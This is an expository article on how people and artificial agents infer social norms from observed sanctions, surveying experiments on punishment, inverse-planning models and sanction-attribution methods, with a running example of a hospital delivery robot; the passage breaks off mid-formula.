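# Learning social norms from observed sanctions and applying them to past actions

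## What are social norms and sanctions?

Social norms are a group's mostly unwritten rules about which behaviour is acceptable. They govern how close to stand to a stranger, how loudly to talk on a train and who goes first at a counter. People learn many of them by watching what happens to someone who breaks one, and researchers in artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether robots and software agents can learn in the same way. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for this kind of learning, gives the example of a new member of staff at a care home, who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. A care robot in the same building would have to learn the same things.

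Someone who learns a norm late may also have already broken it. An employee who discovers on Friday that nobody touches the blue mugs may have been breaking a rule since Monday, and it is not obvious what that means for the employee or anyone else.

### Norms, and some things that resemble them

A social norm is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, upheld by its members' reactions. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people follow it and enough people demand that others follow it too. The paper contrasts lining up to order coffee with putting milk in the coffee. Many people take milk, but they don't demand it of each other, so taking milk is only a widespread preference. Lining up is a norm because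 people also demand that others wait their turn.

Norms also differ from habits in that people demand that others follow them. A porter who always takes the left-hand lift has a habit, and nobody minds if he takes the other one. Even when a whole crowd behaves alike, the cause need not be social. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, point out that people drink a lot of water on a hot day because they are thirsty. By contrast, social incentives keep people queuing.

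Laws are also more explicit than social norms. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) writes that the state explicitly lays down a legal rule, whom it binds, and what happens to those who disobey, whereas a social norm is much less specific, often goes unspoken, and has no identifiable moment of origin. The two can overlap, as with the side of the road people drive on. But a statute has a date, so anyone can look up whether it applied last March, which nobody can do for an unwritten norm like the rule about the blue mugs.

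Finally, people can break a norm, such as a sign reading "staff only", even though they can't walk through a physical barrier like a locked door. In Li and colleagues' environment, an agent can always carry out the forbidden move, and the disapproval comes afterwards.

Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a social norm. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, describe norms as collective patterns of sanctioning. Bicchieri suggests that norms may not exist without sanctions of some kind, though she counts inner ones such as guilt. Malle and colleagues object that a community might have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce. They are probably right about the concept, but an outsider would find it hard to tell an unenforced norm from a shared preference. The outsider would have to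 rely on indirect clues, such as people all waiting in much the same orderly way even though each would rather be served at once.

### Sanction, blame, reproach, punishment

A sanction is any reaction that expresses disapproval of an act, from a frown to a fine. A passenger who frowns at someone taking a phone call in the quiet carriage is sanctioning the call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, body language, open criticism, gossip, ostracism and violence among the ways people enforce norms. Approval, such as praise or a rise in status, is a positive sanction. Malle and colleagues observe that nobody earns praise for standing in line, so positive sanctions are less common than one might expect.

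The scarcity of sanctions makes social norms harder to learn. People usually don't react to good conduct, but they may also fail to react to a violation because they are tired, shy or looking elsewhere. An unsanctioned act, meaning one that drew no visible disapproval, may therefore have been acceptable or a violation that people let pass.

Blame is a judgement that someone is responsible for a violation, whether or not anybody voices it. A host may blame a guest for arriving an hour late and never mention it. Philosophers dispute whether a judgement is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) covers rival theories in which blame is mainly an emotion such as resentment, involves a desire or a change of attitude, or is whatever serves as protest. One argument against the judgement view is that an accomplice may recognise that his partner did wrong and admire him for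 it, so he seems to make the judgement without blaming him. Defining blame as a judgement is useful because it separates blame from its outward expression, which is the only part an observer can see. It also excludes the loose sense in which a hurricane is "to blame" for a wrecked harbour, which means only that the hurricane caused the damage. A robot can likewise cause a tray to spill without being responsible for it.

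Reproach is blame expressed to the person blamed. Bicchieri imagines a group of motorcyclists who all wear a red bandanna and would take offence at a member without one and reproach him. Punishment is harm or loss imposed on someone in response to an act, as when an amateur football team leaves out a player who keeps missing practice. Biologists have traditionally used the word more strictly, for cases where the punisher also loses something by punishing, but Andrews and colleagues note that researchers on human norms use it broadly. The terms overlap. A telling-off, for example, is both a sanction and a reproach, and arguably a mild punishment if it embarrasses its target.

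### Two jobs

A sanction can show that a norm exists. Malle and colleagues write that chiding someone for pushing into a queue reveals the prohibition to both the offender and anyone watching. A sanction can also give people a reason to comply, since it penalises the act. Economists tend to favour this second description, in which people obey when the expected penalty outweighs the gain from breaking the norm. Bicchieri thinks it is incomplete because people follow most norms as default rules, without thinking about penalties, and care about what others do and expect as well as about the consequences of a lapse.

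*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) tested punishment and messages about the norm, separately and together, in a laboratory. Groups of four played thirty rounds of a public goods game, in which the group earns most if everyone pays into a common pot, but each player earns most by keeping their money. Contributions could range from 0 to 20. In rounds 11 to 20, some groups could only punish, with a player spending one unit to take three from another. Others could only send a message stating how much one should contribute and why, and others could do both. The experimenters withdrew these options for the last ten rounds. Average contributions were as follows.

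| What players could do in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punish only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Do both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Players who could both send messages and punish contributed most, and they needed far less punishment, about 0.16 points per member against 1.24 in the groups that could only punish. The comparison is a little less clean than the middle column suggests, because the punish-only groups started lower and part of their gap existed before any punishment. Relative to their own first ten rounds, the groups still rank in the same order, with gains of 1.57 with messages, 4.40 with punishment and 6.23 with both. The messages could also do more than inform, since one of the three reasons a sender could choose was that failing to contribute would have consequences. Even so, the result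 fits the idea that people punished without explanation have to guess what they should have done, and that they become less likely to follow an instruction with no penalty attached once others ignore it.

A punisher's motives also complicate the message a sanction sends. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found that when punishers were paid, their targets later contributed less to others.

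### A morning on a ward

For example, a delivery robot might work on a hospital ward where people queue at a desk. It can reach the far side of the queue by going round the end or by cutting between two people who are waiting. Its log for one morning has four entries, which record only what the robot perceived.

| Time | Who | Act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | The robot | Tries to cut through the queue | A trolley blocks its way |
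| 09:00 | A visitor | Cuts through | Nobody reacts |
| 09:10 | The robot | Cuts through | Nobody reacts |
| 09:20 | Another visitor | Cuts through | Someone tells the visitor off |

Only the last entry contains a sanction. At 08:50 the trolley blocked the robot's attempt, but a trolley expresses no disapproval, and the log contains no evidence that anybody pushed it there on purpose. The acts at 09:00 and 09:10 were unsanctioned. The telling-off at 09:20 was a firsthand sanction for the visitor who received it and an observed sanction for the robot, meaning one that a learner sees someone else receive.

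The robot now has some reason to think that cutting through is unacceptable. This raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

The telling-off is evidence that a norm now exists, though one person's irritation doesn't establish how the group classifies the behaviour. *Why Was I Sanctioned?*, a short paper by Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis in *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), argues that people's beliefs about what others expect of them can't be observed directly. A learner has to infer these beliefs, and some sanctions come from mistakes, delayed reactions or revenge.

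*Was the norm in force earlier?* A norm is in force at a given time if the group upholds it then, whether or not the learner knows it. The log is consistent with two histories. The ward may have kept its queue closed for years, and the people waiting at 09:00 and 09:10 didn't object, in which case the robot should mark its own act at 09:10 as a violation. Or a nurse may have asked everyone at 09:15 to close up the line, in which case the robot should leave that act marked as acceptable. Using a norm learned later to mark an earlier act as a violation or as acceptable is called reclassification. The present norm alone can't settle how to mark the earlier act. For example, someone who smoked at an office desk in 1960 did something that colleagues would not tolerate today, but that most offices then accepted.

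Retroactive accountability means blaming or punishing someone for an earlier act under a norm that the person learned, or the group created, only afterwards. Reclassifying an act does not automatically make anyone accountable for it. A guest who keeps his shoes on in a house where everyone removes them has broken the household's norm, but most hosts would not hold it against him if he had no way of knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on blame describes innocent ignorance as something that seems to excuse bad behaviour, and it treats beings that cannot reflect on how to behave as exempt from blame. The robot may qualify on both grounds, but the visitor at 09:00 may have known that people on the ward go round, and so may qualify on neither. Bicchieri also accepts that others did the same as a reasonable excuse for breaking social norms, though not moral ones. This excuse could apply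 to the robot, which at 09:10 had just watched a visitor cut through without trouble.

### Reinforcement learning and Bayesian updating

Li and colleagues, building on work by Gillian Hadfield and others, define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's own behaviour. Attempts to give machines this ability rely heavily on two general ideas about learning.

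Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. After each action, the agent receives a reward and adjusts its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. Over many rounds it comes to prefer actions with higher estimates, while still occasionally trying others in case they turn out better. Suppose a newcomer to a library values taking a phone call at 2. She takes one, the reader opposite glares, and the reward for the whole episode is −4. If she moves her estimate a quarter of the way towards each new reward, it falls from 2 to 0.5. After a few more glares, she will take her calls outside.

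The Gureckis Lab's teaching material compares this kind of feedback to a school grade, which shows a student how well she did but not what to do. A lower score shows that an action went badly, but the cause could be a glare or a dropped connection. On the ward, a robot that learned from reward alone might treat a trolley in its path and a telling-off as the same kind of setback. Designers can add a separate penalty for disapproval, as Li and colleagues do. At each step, their newcomer receives its task reward, minus a fixed amount if it has just been sanctioned. The newcomer also sees other agents being sanctioned, but this does not change its reward, and it has to work out for itself what those sanctions mean.

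Bayesian updating works on beliefs instead of scores. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, observes something, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the observation more likely. In its simplest form the rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

In the library example, suppose the newcomer thinks a norm against phone calls is as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. She guesses that a call would draw a glare 40% of the time if there is a norm and 10% of the time if there isn't, since some readers are bad-tempered. After seeing one glare, she multiplies the odds by four, and the probability of a norm rises from 50% to 80%. Then another reader takes a call and nobody reacts. This had a 60% chance of happening with the norm and 90% without it, so the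 odds shrink by a third and the probability falls to about 73%. The silence is only weak evidence against the norm, because people often fail to react even when there is one. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to whole sets of rules, which simulated agents infer by watching experienced members of a community.

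The methods also differ in how they treat past actions. A reinforcement learner's estimates guide its next action and, in their basic form, don't evaluate its earlier ones. A Bayesian learner can consider hypotheses about the past as easily as hypotheses about the present. For example, it can consider whether the people on the ward already objected to cutting through at ten past nine but didn't say so.

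## What does a sanction tell an observer about a norm?

The newcomer in the library used a single number to account for bad-tempered readers. Most people would also consider who was glaring. A glare from a librarian who has already hushed three other readers is better evidence of a norm than an identical glare from the caller's ex-husband, who may have personal reasons for it. To learn a norm from a sanction, an observer has to assess the person who applied it, often with little information about that person except the sanction itself.

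Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a mathematical model of how people form both judgements at once. In the model, an authority, such as a teacher or a judge, catches someone in an act and decides whether and how harshly to punish it.

### From motives to punishment and back

The model assumes that observers have a rough theory of how authorities decide. In this theory, an authority weighs three consequences of every possible response, including doing nothing: the cost or benefit to the authority, the harm to the target (the person who did the act), and whether the severity of the response is in proportion to the wrongness of the act. In shorter symbols than the paper's, the total value of a response is:

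total = (b × T) + (k₁ × j × J) + (k₂ × s × S)

T, J and S are the consequences for the target, for justice and for the authority itself. The constants k₁ and k₂ put them on a common scale. The weights b, j and s describe the authority's character.

The weight s represents selfishness and ranges from 0 to 1. S is positive if the authority gains by punishing, for instance by keeping a fine, and negative if punishing takes effort or risks retaliation. The higher s is, the more these gains and losses affect the decision.

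The weight b is the authority's bias for or against the target and runs from −0.5 to 0.5. T is zero when the authority does nothing and becomes more negative as the punishment gets harsher. An authority with a positive b therefore punishes this target more leniently. When b is negative, any punishment makes bT positive, so the authority finds harming the target attractive in itself. An impartial authority has a b close to zero.

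The weight j represents the authority's concern for justice and also runs from 0 to 1. The justice term, J, is highest when the response is as severe as the act is wrong, and it falls if the response is too lenient or too harsh. Only J depends on how wrong the act is. If j is near zero, wrongness hardly affects what the authority does, so an observer can learn very little about wrongness from its punishments.

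Authorities tend to choose the response with the highest total. The probability of each response is proportional to e^(β × total), so an authority with a larger β chooses the highest-total response more consistently.

The observer then works backwards from the authority's response to infer how wrong the act was and how biased, selfish and concerned for justice the authority is. Psychologists call this inverse planning. The observer uses Bayesian updating, as in the library example, but over combinations of these four unknowns.

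For example, suppose a swimmer does handstands in the shallow end of a pool, and an onlooker doesn't know whether people there mind. The attendant can do nothing, send the swimmer out for ten minutes or ban him for the day. A fair attendant has j = 0.8 and b = 0. A biased one, who dislikes this swimmer, has j = 0.2 and b = −0.5. Neither gains or loses by punishing. With β at 5 and simple values for the constants, the formula gives these probabilities:

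| Attendant | Handstands are | Does nothing | Sends him out | Bans him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | harmless | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Fair | moderately wrong | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Biased | harmless | 13% | 28% | 59% |
| Biased | moderately wrong | 5% | 30% | 64% |

A fair attendant is nearly seven times as likely to send the swimmer out if handstands are wrong as if they are harmless, while a biased attendant is almost equally likely to do so in either case. An onlooker who starts out 50% confident that handstands are wrong and sees the swimmer sent out should become about 87% confident if she knows the attendant is fair, but only 52% confident if she knows he is biased.

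### Testing the model on invented societies

Radkani and colleagues ran three preregistered online studies with 1,254 English-speaking adults in the United States. Participants read short stories set in imaginary societies, so that they would have no settled opinions about the acts. In one story, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was, both before learning how the authority responded and again for each of the three possible responses.

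Study 1 gave 358 people stories with different background information. Some stories described the authority as caring about justice, or as not particularly caring about it. Others described the act as harmful, somewhat wrong or harmless, and some did neither. When people knew only that the authority was just, they rated the act 1.28 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. When they knew only that the authority cared little about justice, the difference was about 0.70 points. The paper describes punishment by this second kind of authority as failing to communicate wrongness, which seems too strong, since the effect was still about half as large as with a just authority. The difference was smaller still, about 0.28 points, when the story had already described the act as harmless.

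People's ratings of the authority depended just as much on what they already believed about the act. They rated an authority who punished as 2.22 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing if they thought the act was wrong, but about 1.48 points less concerned if they thought it was harmless. They also suspected favouritism when an authority left a serious wrong unpunished.

Study 2, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was the target's ally, competitor or neither. People learned more about the act from responses that went against the relationship, such as an ally punishing or a competitor doing nothing. This effect was clear when people knew nothing else about the authority, but narrowly missed statistical significance when the story had described the authority as just. In the model, an ally has a motive to be lenient, so punishment from an ally needs another explanation,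 most obviously that the act was wrong.

Study 3, with 361 people, varied whether the authority lost something by punishing, gained something or neither. Authorities who acted against their own interest seemed less selfish. The loss or gain made no difference to how wrong people thought the act was, but they had already read in the stories how wrong it was, so they had little left to learn from the punishment. Alam and Rai's experiments with paid punishers are better evidence that a profit motive can weaken what people learn about a norm from punishment.

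The researchers set the model's parameters using study 1, then used them unchanged to predict how beliefs would shift in studies 2 and 3. They compared these predictions with those of simple regressions that used the harm to the target, with or without the authority's loss or gain. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual shifts.

| Judgement | Inverse planning model | Better of the two regressions |
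|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The result for selfishness is the weakest, partly because the model doesn't reproduce people's tendency to call an unfair punisher selfish whether or not the punisher gained anything. The stories are also limited in what they can show, because participants reported beliefs without ever having to act on them and always knew which act the punishment was for. An observer in real life may not know which act is being punished.

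### Opposite lessons from the same punishment

The pool example also shows how two reasonable people can disagree more after seeing the same event. Suppose Ana and Ben both watch the attendant send the swimmer out. Beforehand, Ana is 90% sure that the attendant is fair and has no idea whether handstands are harmless. Ben is 90% sure that handstands are harmless and has no idea whether the attendant is fair. Both apply Bayes' rule to the probabilities in the table above.

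Ana's belief that handstands are wrong rises from 50% to 85%, and her trust in the attendant rises slightly, to 93%. Ben's rises only from 10% to 23%, and his belief that the attendant is fair falls from 50% to 40%. Neither has made a mistake, because each held on to the belief they were surer of and adjusted the other. As a result, Ana mostly learned about handstands, while Ben mostly learned to be wary of the attendant.

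Observers can still disagree about whether an act is wrong after seeing it punished repeatedly. In a fourth study, Radkani and colleagues had 165 people read about an authority harshly punishing four people for the same act on four consecutive days. Beforehand, one group had learned that the act was wrong, a second only that the authority was just, and a third that the act was harmless. After the fourth punishment, the first two groups' average ratings of wrongness differed by only 0.05 points. The first and third groups had both started out uncertain about the authority's concern for justice, but the third ended up 1.66 points below the first on that measure and 2.00 points below it on wrongness. Repetition didn't bring these two groups together because an unfair authority would also have punished all four people.

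No group in these studies came to think better of an act because an authority punished it, but punishment can have that effect elsewhere. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, an earlier and smaller version of the work, cite research on music file sharing from the early 2000s. Young adults who had never shared files judged it more unethical when they learned of stiffer penalties, whereas those who had shared files judged it less unethical. The current model can't produce this reversal. The 2025 paper suggests that the model would need to include observers who think the authority benefits from suppressing acts that are right.

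### Sanctions as messages

In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments on whether people treat punishment as an incentive or as a message. Participants expected harmless punishments that communicated something to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless ones. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected people to learn more from it when the message was easier to work out. These results concern people's expectations, so they don't establish that harmless punishments work as well as harmful ones.

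People who give rewards and punishments seem to think of them in a similar way. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) describes two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. Their feedback looked more like comments on each action than like rewards for the animal to accumulate. Suppose an owner praises a dog for every step towards its basket and ignores every step away. A dog that understands the praise as a comment will walk to the basket, but one that only wants as much praise as possible can keep walking back and forth to get more.

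What a sanction communicates can also vary. Across four experiments with 890 people, *Crime Because Punishment?* (2020) found that information about punishment affected how harmful people judged an act to be. Mott and Solomon (2025) distinguish punishments aimed at an action from punishments aimed at a person. When a recipient mistook one kind for the other, participants expected the recipient's later behaviour to follow the kind the recipient believed it was, rather than the kind it actually was.

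The inverse planning model measures punishment by how much harm it does, so it would treat a harmless reprimand the same as doing nothing, unless embarrassment counts as harm. This is a limitation because people enforce most everyday norms with reprimands and milder reactions. Radkani and colleagues leave reprimands to future work. A learner that judged a norm's strength by the size of the penalty would probably underrate queuing and overrate parking rules.

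Sanctioners may also care what the audience thinks of them. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) adds a term for reputation to a similar formula. In its simulations, punishers who want to seem unselfish punish more when it costs them something and less when they profit from it. In published experiments, people likewise spent more on punishing an unfair player when a future partner was watching, and were less willing to punish when offered a small payment for it. The researchers chose parameter values to illustrate these patterns and didn't fit them to the data, so the agreement is only suggestive. A sanction performed for an audience can still be informative, because someone who puts on a show of outrage at queue-jumping presumably expects the onlookers to disapprove of it too, and that expectation is evidence of a norm.

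A stated reason can remove some of the doubt about a punisher's motives. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (2016) reports that the chance to hit back at punishers damaged cooperation only when players couldn't communicate. The paper suggests that this is because once players have stated a norm, they see punishment as enforcing it and not as a personal attack. This may also help explain why groups needed so little punishment when Andrighetto and colleagues let them send messages as well as punish.

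### Punishment by victims and by third parties

A person who loses their place in a queue has reasons to be angry whether or not the group has a norm against pushing in. In *The source of punishment matters*, Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) tested whether observers take this into account. They used a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division.

In the first experiment, 122 students at a Chinese university learned that a player with 100 points had given away only 20. They then read a message to that player: "You are selfish. You shouldn't think only of yourself." Half believed the message came from the player who had received the 20 points, and half believed it came from an uninvolved third party. Afterwards, the students estimated how much others would give and how much others would approve of giving, and anonymously divided points themselves.

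| Average, out of 100 points | Victim's message | Third party's message |
|---|---|---|
| What others would give | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| What others would approve of | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| What the student gave | 31.5 | 37.1 |

The same words therefore had more influence when they came from someone with nothing at stake. A second experiment with 120 students replaced the message with a fine that most victims or most third parties had chosen to impose, and the pattern was the same. Neither experiment included a group that saw no punishment, so they can't rule out that punishment by victims also teaches a good deal, though less than punishment by third parties.

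In both experiments, the students' generosity correlated with their beliefs about what others would give, but not with their beliefs about what others would approve of. An observer can evidently change its behaviour after a sanction because it has revised its view of what is common, even if its view of what the group demands hasn't changed. If a robot starts going round the queue after seeing a visitor told off, that alone doesn't show that it has learned a norm.

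### Learning how to punish

People also learn from one another when and how to punish. Researchers call the informal rules about reacting to violations metanorms. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 people in Quebec, nearly all of them women, how they would react to everyday violations such as swearing at a daycare. They could do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender or confront them. The participants then saw how 22 other people had reacted to different violations, with 15 of the 22 choosing the same kind of punishment, and answered the original questions again.

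People who had mostly seen one kind of sanction became more likely to choose it. The estimated chance rose from 2.6% to 6.0% for gossip, from 1.2% to 2.7% for avoidance, and from 1.0% to 1.6% for confrontation. These shifts were small, but they carried over to violations that participants had not seen anyone punish. Overall, participants' ratings of how inappropriate the behaviour was did not change. A group can thus become more punitive without becoming stricter about what it considers acceptable, and an observer who counted sanctions would wrongly conclude that its standards had become stricter.

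Before the participants saw anyone else's reactions, they chose to do nothing 73% of the time. When people do nothing this often, an observer can learn very little from the absence of a sanction about whether they minded an act.

Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2019) found in *Crowdsourcing punishment* that people also punish because others do. In their first experiment, each participant received an unfair share of $10 and could accept it, raise their own payment to match the other player's, or reverse the split so that the other player got the smaller share. Before choosing, they saw what four fellow victims had decided. As the number of punishers rose from none to all four, the estimated chance of punishing rose by as much as 30 percentage points. Across the five experiments, with 399 people, the largest increase was 40%. Participants who judged on someone else's behalf, as jurors do, were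 less easily swayed than victims and paid more attention to how serious the violation was.

Several sanctions may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem. In the library, where one glare multiplied the odds of a norm by four, three independent glares would multiply them by 64 and raise the newcomer's confidence from 50% to over 98%. But if the second and third readers glared only because the first one did, the three glares provide no more evidence than one, and her confidence should rise only to 80%.

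There is some evidence that people look for the standard behind a series of punishments rather than just memorising each case. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through lear�ning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), participants accepted or rejected divisions of money on behalf of another person, called the Teacher. Rejecting an offer left both sides with nothing, so it punished the person who made it. After each decision, participants found out what the Teacher would have wanted. Some Teachers rejected only offers that short-changed them, while others also rejected offers that unfairly favoured them, which few people do.

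Participants with the second kind of Teacher became more willing to reject offers that unfairly favoured them. In the first experiment, with 200 people, their rejection rate for the most lopsided of these offers rose by 15 percentage points more than the other group's. The second experiment, also with 200 people, gave no feedback on the most extreme offers, and the difference was still 12 points. A model in which learners estimated the Teacher's general dislike of inequality fitted their choices better than reinforcement learning models, including one that could generalise between similar offers. Without a neutral Teacher for comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference came from one group learning to reject and how much from the other learning to accept.

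### What an artificial learner has to represent

A machine that counts every sanction equally as evidence against the act will pick up the prejudices of whoever sanctions most. To avoid this, it has to keep separate estimates of the act and of the person reacting to it. The estimate of the person should cover at least whether they gain from the sanction, whether the act harmed them, what their relationship to the target is, and whether they are copying other people.

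The learner can't recover all of this from a single sanction, because too many combinations of motives would produce the same one. The fourth study by Radkani and colleagues suggests that repetitions of the same sanction may not help either. The learner needs cases in which the possible motives would lead to different reactions, such as when a sanctioner tells off a friend, gives up something to object, or reacts to the same act by two different people.

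On the ward, the robot should therefore find out who told off the visitor at 09:20. A rebuke from a cleaner who wasn't in the queue would be better evidence of a norm than one from the person the visitor had pushed past. Suppose the robot finds that whoever gave the rebuke was also there at 09:00 and said nothing when the first visitor cut through. Perhaps they didn't notice, or they have something against the second visitor, or the ward closed up its queue at 09:15. In the experiments, the authority always caught the target in the act, so doing nothing was a decision. The robot can't assume that anyone saw the act, so it has to estimate how likely that is and how often people there speak up when they see such an act.

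Even a fair sanctioner can mislead an observer about a norm. The inverse planning model assumes that the authority knows how wrong an act is and that the observer wants to find out. But a social norm belongs to a group, and an impartial visitor may sincerely object to things that nobody else on the ward minds. The learner would need to represent each person's own standards as well as what those standards have in common. An independent objection from someone else would then be stronger evidence of a norm than a second objection from the same visitor, which would mostly reflect that visitor's own standards.

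Bias is hardest to detect when it looks like a rule about roles. A norm can legitimately treat people differently. For example, most wards would let a nurse cut through the queue in an emergency but expect visitors to go round it. A porter who tells off only young visitors produces similar data. The learner can check whether other people make the same distinction and whether they are willing to give a reason for it. But if everyone on the ward is harsher with young people, the check will indicate a norm, and by the definition used here that result will be correct. The norm would still be unfair, and learning it correctly would not by itself be a reason for the robot to help enforce it.

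## Which earlier act or attempt was the sanction for?

Most sanctions follow several acts, unlike the punishments in Radkani and colleagues' stories. A passenger might board a bus with a hot takeaway, talk loudly on her phone and put her feet on a seat before someone mutters "unbelievable". An onlooker can't tell which of the three acts prompted the remark. The person may instead have been reacting to the passenger's failure to offer her seat to a man on crutches.

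### Searching backwards from a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, designed a method for the harder case, in which people object to something that someone didn't do. Their software agents visit a simulated restaurant where some customers tip and waiters sometimes yell at those who don't. A newcomer can recognise the ordinary acts (arriving, ordering, eating, paying, tipping and leaving) and knows that a yell is a sanction, but it doesn't know what the waiters are yelling about. It searches for the reason as follows:

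1. It divides the events it remembers into episodes, each covering one customer's dealings with one waiter.
2. It separates the episodes that contain a sanction from those that don't.
3. In the sanctioned episodes, it finds the sequences of acts that often come before a sanction.
4. It looks for the same sequences in the unsanctioned episodes and notes which extra acts go with them there. An extra act that is usually present is a candidate for what the sanctioned customers left out.

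In the paper's example, every sanctioned customer paid and then left. In two of the six unsanctioned episodes, the customer also paid and left, but tipped in between. The newcomer therefore suspects that customers have to tip. Because the records often fit several norms equally well, it uses data mining only to narrow down what to ask, then asks a nearby agent whether the suspected norm is real.

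Grouping events by pairs of people works when the waiter yells at the offender. If another customer objects instead, the episode for those two customers omits everything the offender did with the waiter, including paying. This is a drawback because rebukes from uninvolved people tend to be better evidence of a norm.

The observer's settings include the history length, which is how much it remembers in total, and the window size, which is how many events before a sanction it examines. Two thresholds set how regularly a sequence must appear, first in the sanctioned episodes and then in the unsanctioned ones. With both thresholds at 100%, the observer produced 9 candidate norms, and with both at 50% it produced 57. The strictest setting isn't always best, because the waiters didn't sanction every non-tipper. Some unsanctioned visits therefore contain no tip either, and an observer that required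 a perfect pattern could miss the norm.

The simulation had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't and 4 waiters. The table shows Savarimuthu and colleagues' results for different window sizes.

| Events examined before each sanction | Tipping was the only candidate | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 4 |
| 2 | 30% | more than 2 |
| 3 | 55% | fewer than 2 |
| 5 | 85% | 1 |

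These figures come from 20 searches at each window size, so 5% is a single search. With a window of one event, the observer listed tipping among several candidates in 65% of searches and missed it in the remaining 30%. A longer window helps because it shows more of what the sanctioned customer did. An observer that sees only that a customer left before the yell can suspect that he forgot to order, eat, pay or tip. If it also sees him order, eat and pay, only the tip is missing. Going from five events to ten made no difference because no more than five events came before a sanction in this restaurant.

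For a prohibition, a longer window can have the opposite effect. Suppose the visitor told off on the ward at 09:20 had come in talking on the phone, then cut through the queue, then put a wet umbrella on the desk. A robot that examined only the last act would attribute the reprimand to the umbrella. With a window of two acts, cutting through the queue would also be a candidate, and with three, so would the phone call. The robot would need further incidents to rule any of them out. It couldn't rule out every act that had previously drawn no reaction, because that would rule out cutting through the queue, which drew none at 09:00 or 09:10.

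Observing what people avoid can help identify which act was sanctioned. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, note that learning from sanctions is difficult where nearly everyone complies, since there are few violations to punish. In their method, the observer infers people's goals, lists the other ways they could have reached them, and looks for steps that nobody takes. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could all change planes in London but none ever does, there may be a norm against it. The basic version assumes that nobody breaks the norms, though an extension allows for violations. The observer must also know the ordinary drawbacks of each option, or it might conclude that a road is forbidden when people avoid it because of potholes. On the ward, if most people walk the long way round when the gap would be quicker, cutting through becomes a more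 likely reason for the telling-off than the umbrella.

### Late and early reactions

The window in the restaurant case holds a fixed number of events, so the offence can drop out of it if the reaction is slow. If a nurse finishes a phone call before speaking to a visitor about an offence, the visitor may have hung up his coat, read a notice and sat down in the meantime. A robot with a window of three events would then have only innocent acts to choose from. The obvious remedy is to keep a longer record and give more weight to acts that happened about as long ago as people usually take to react, but that delay varies with the person and with how busy they are.

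People also react to things that haven't happened yet. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, observed people training a simulated robot by giving it rewards. The trainers used rewards both to comment on the robot's last action and to encourage the action they wanted next. Suppose a robot puts down a spoon and turns towards a bowl, and its trainer rewards it in the hope that it will pick the bowl up. A robot that applies the reward to its last completed act will learn to put down spoons. Thomaz (2006) points out in a companion paper that reinforcement learning can handle delayed rewards, but its standard model doesn't allow for rewards given before the action. When Thomaz and Breazeal let the robot take guidance about its next action, its learning improved on several measures.

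Disapproval can also come before an act is finished, as when a host glares at a guest who is reaching for the last slice of cake. An observer who records only finished acts would connect the glare with whatever the guest did before reaching. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, note that people can foresee the delayed result of a behaviour and respond to it at once. An immediate response is easier to connect with its cause, provided that the learner has some idea of what the other person expected to happen.

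### Silence and ambiguous signals

A learner also has to decide what it means when nobody reacts. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat the answer as dependent on the trainer's habits. With a dog trainer who hands out treats and rarely scolds, a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. With a trainer who only scolds, no reaction suggests that the dog did well.

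In their model, the trainer misjudges an act with probability ε. If she thinks the act was correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. The chances of silence are therefore:

after a correct act: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

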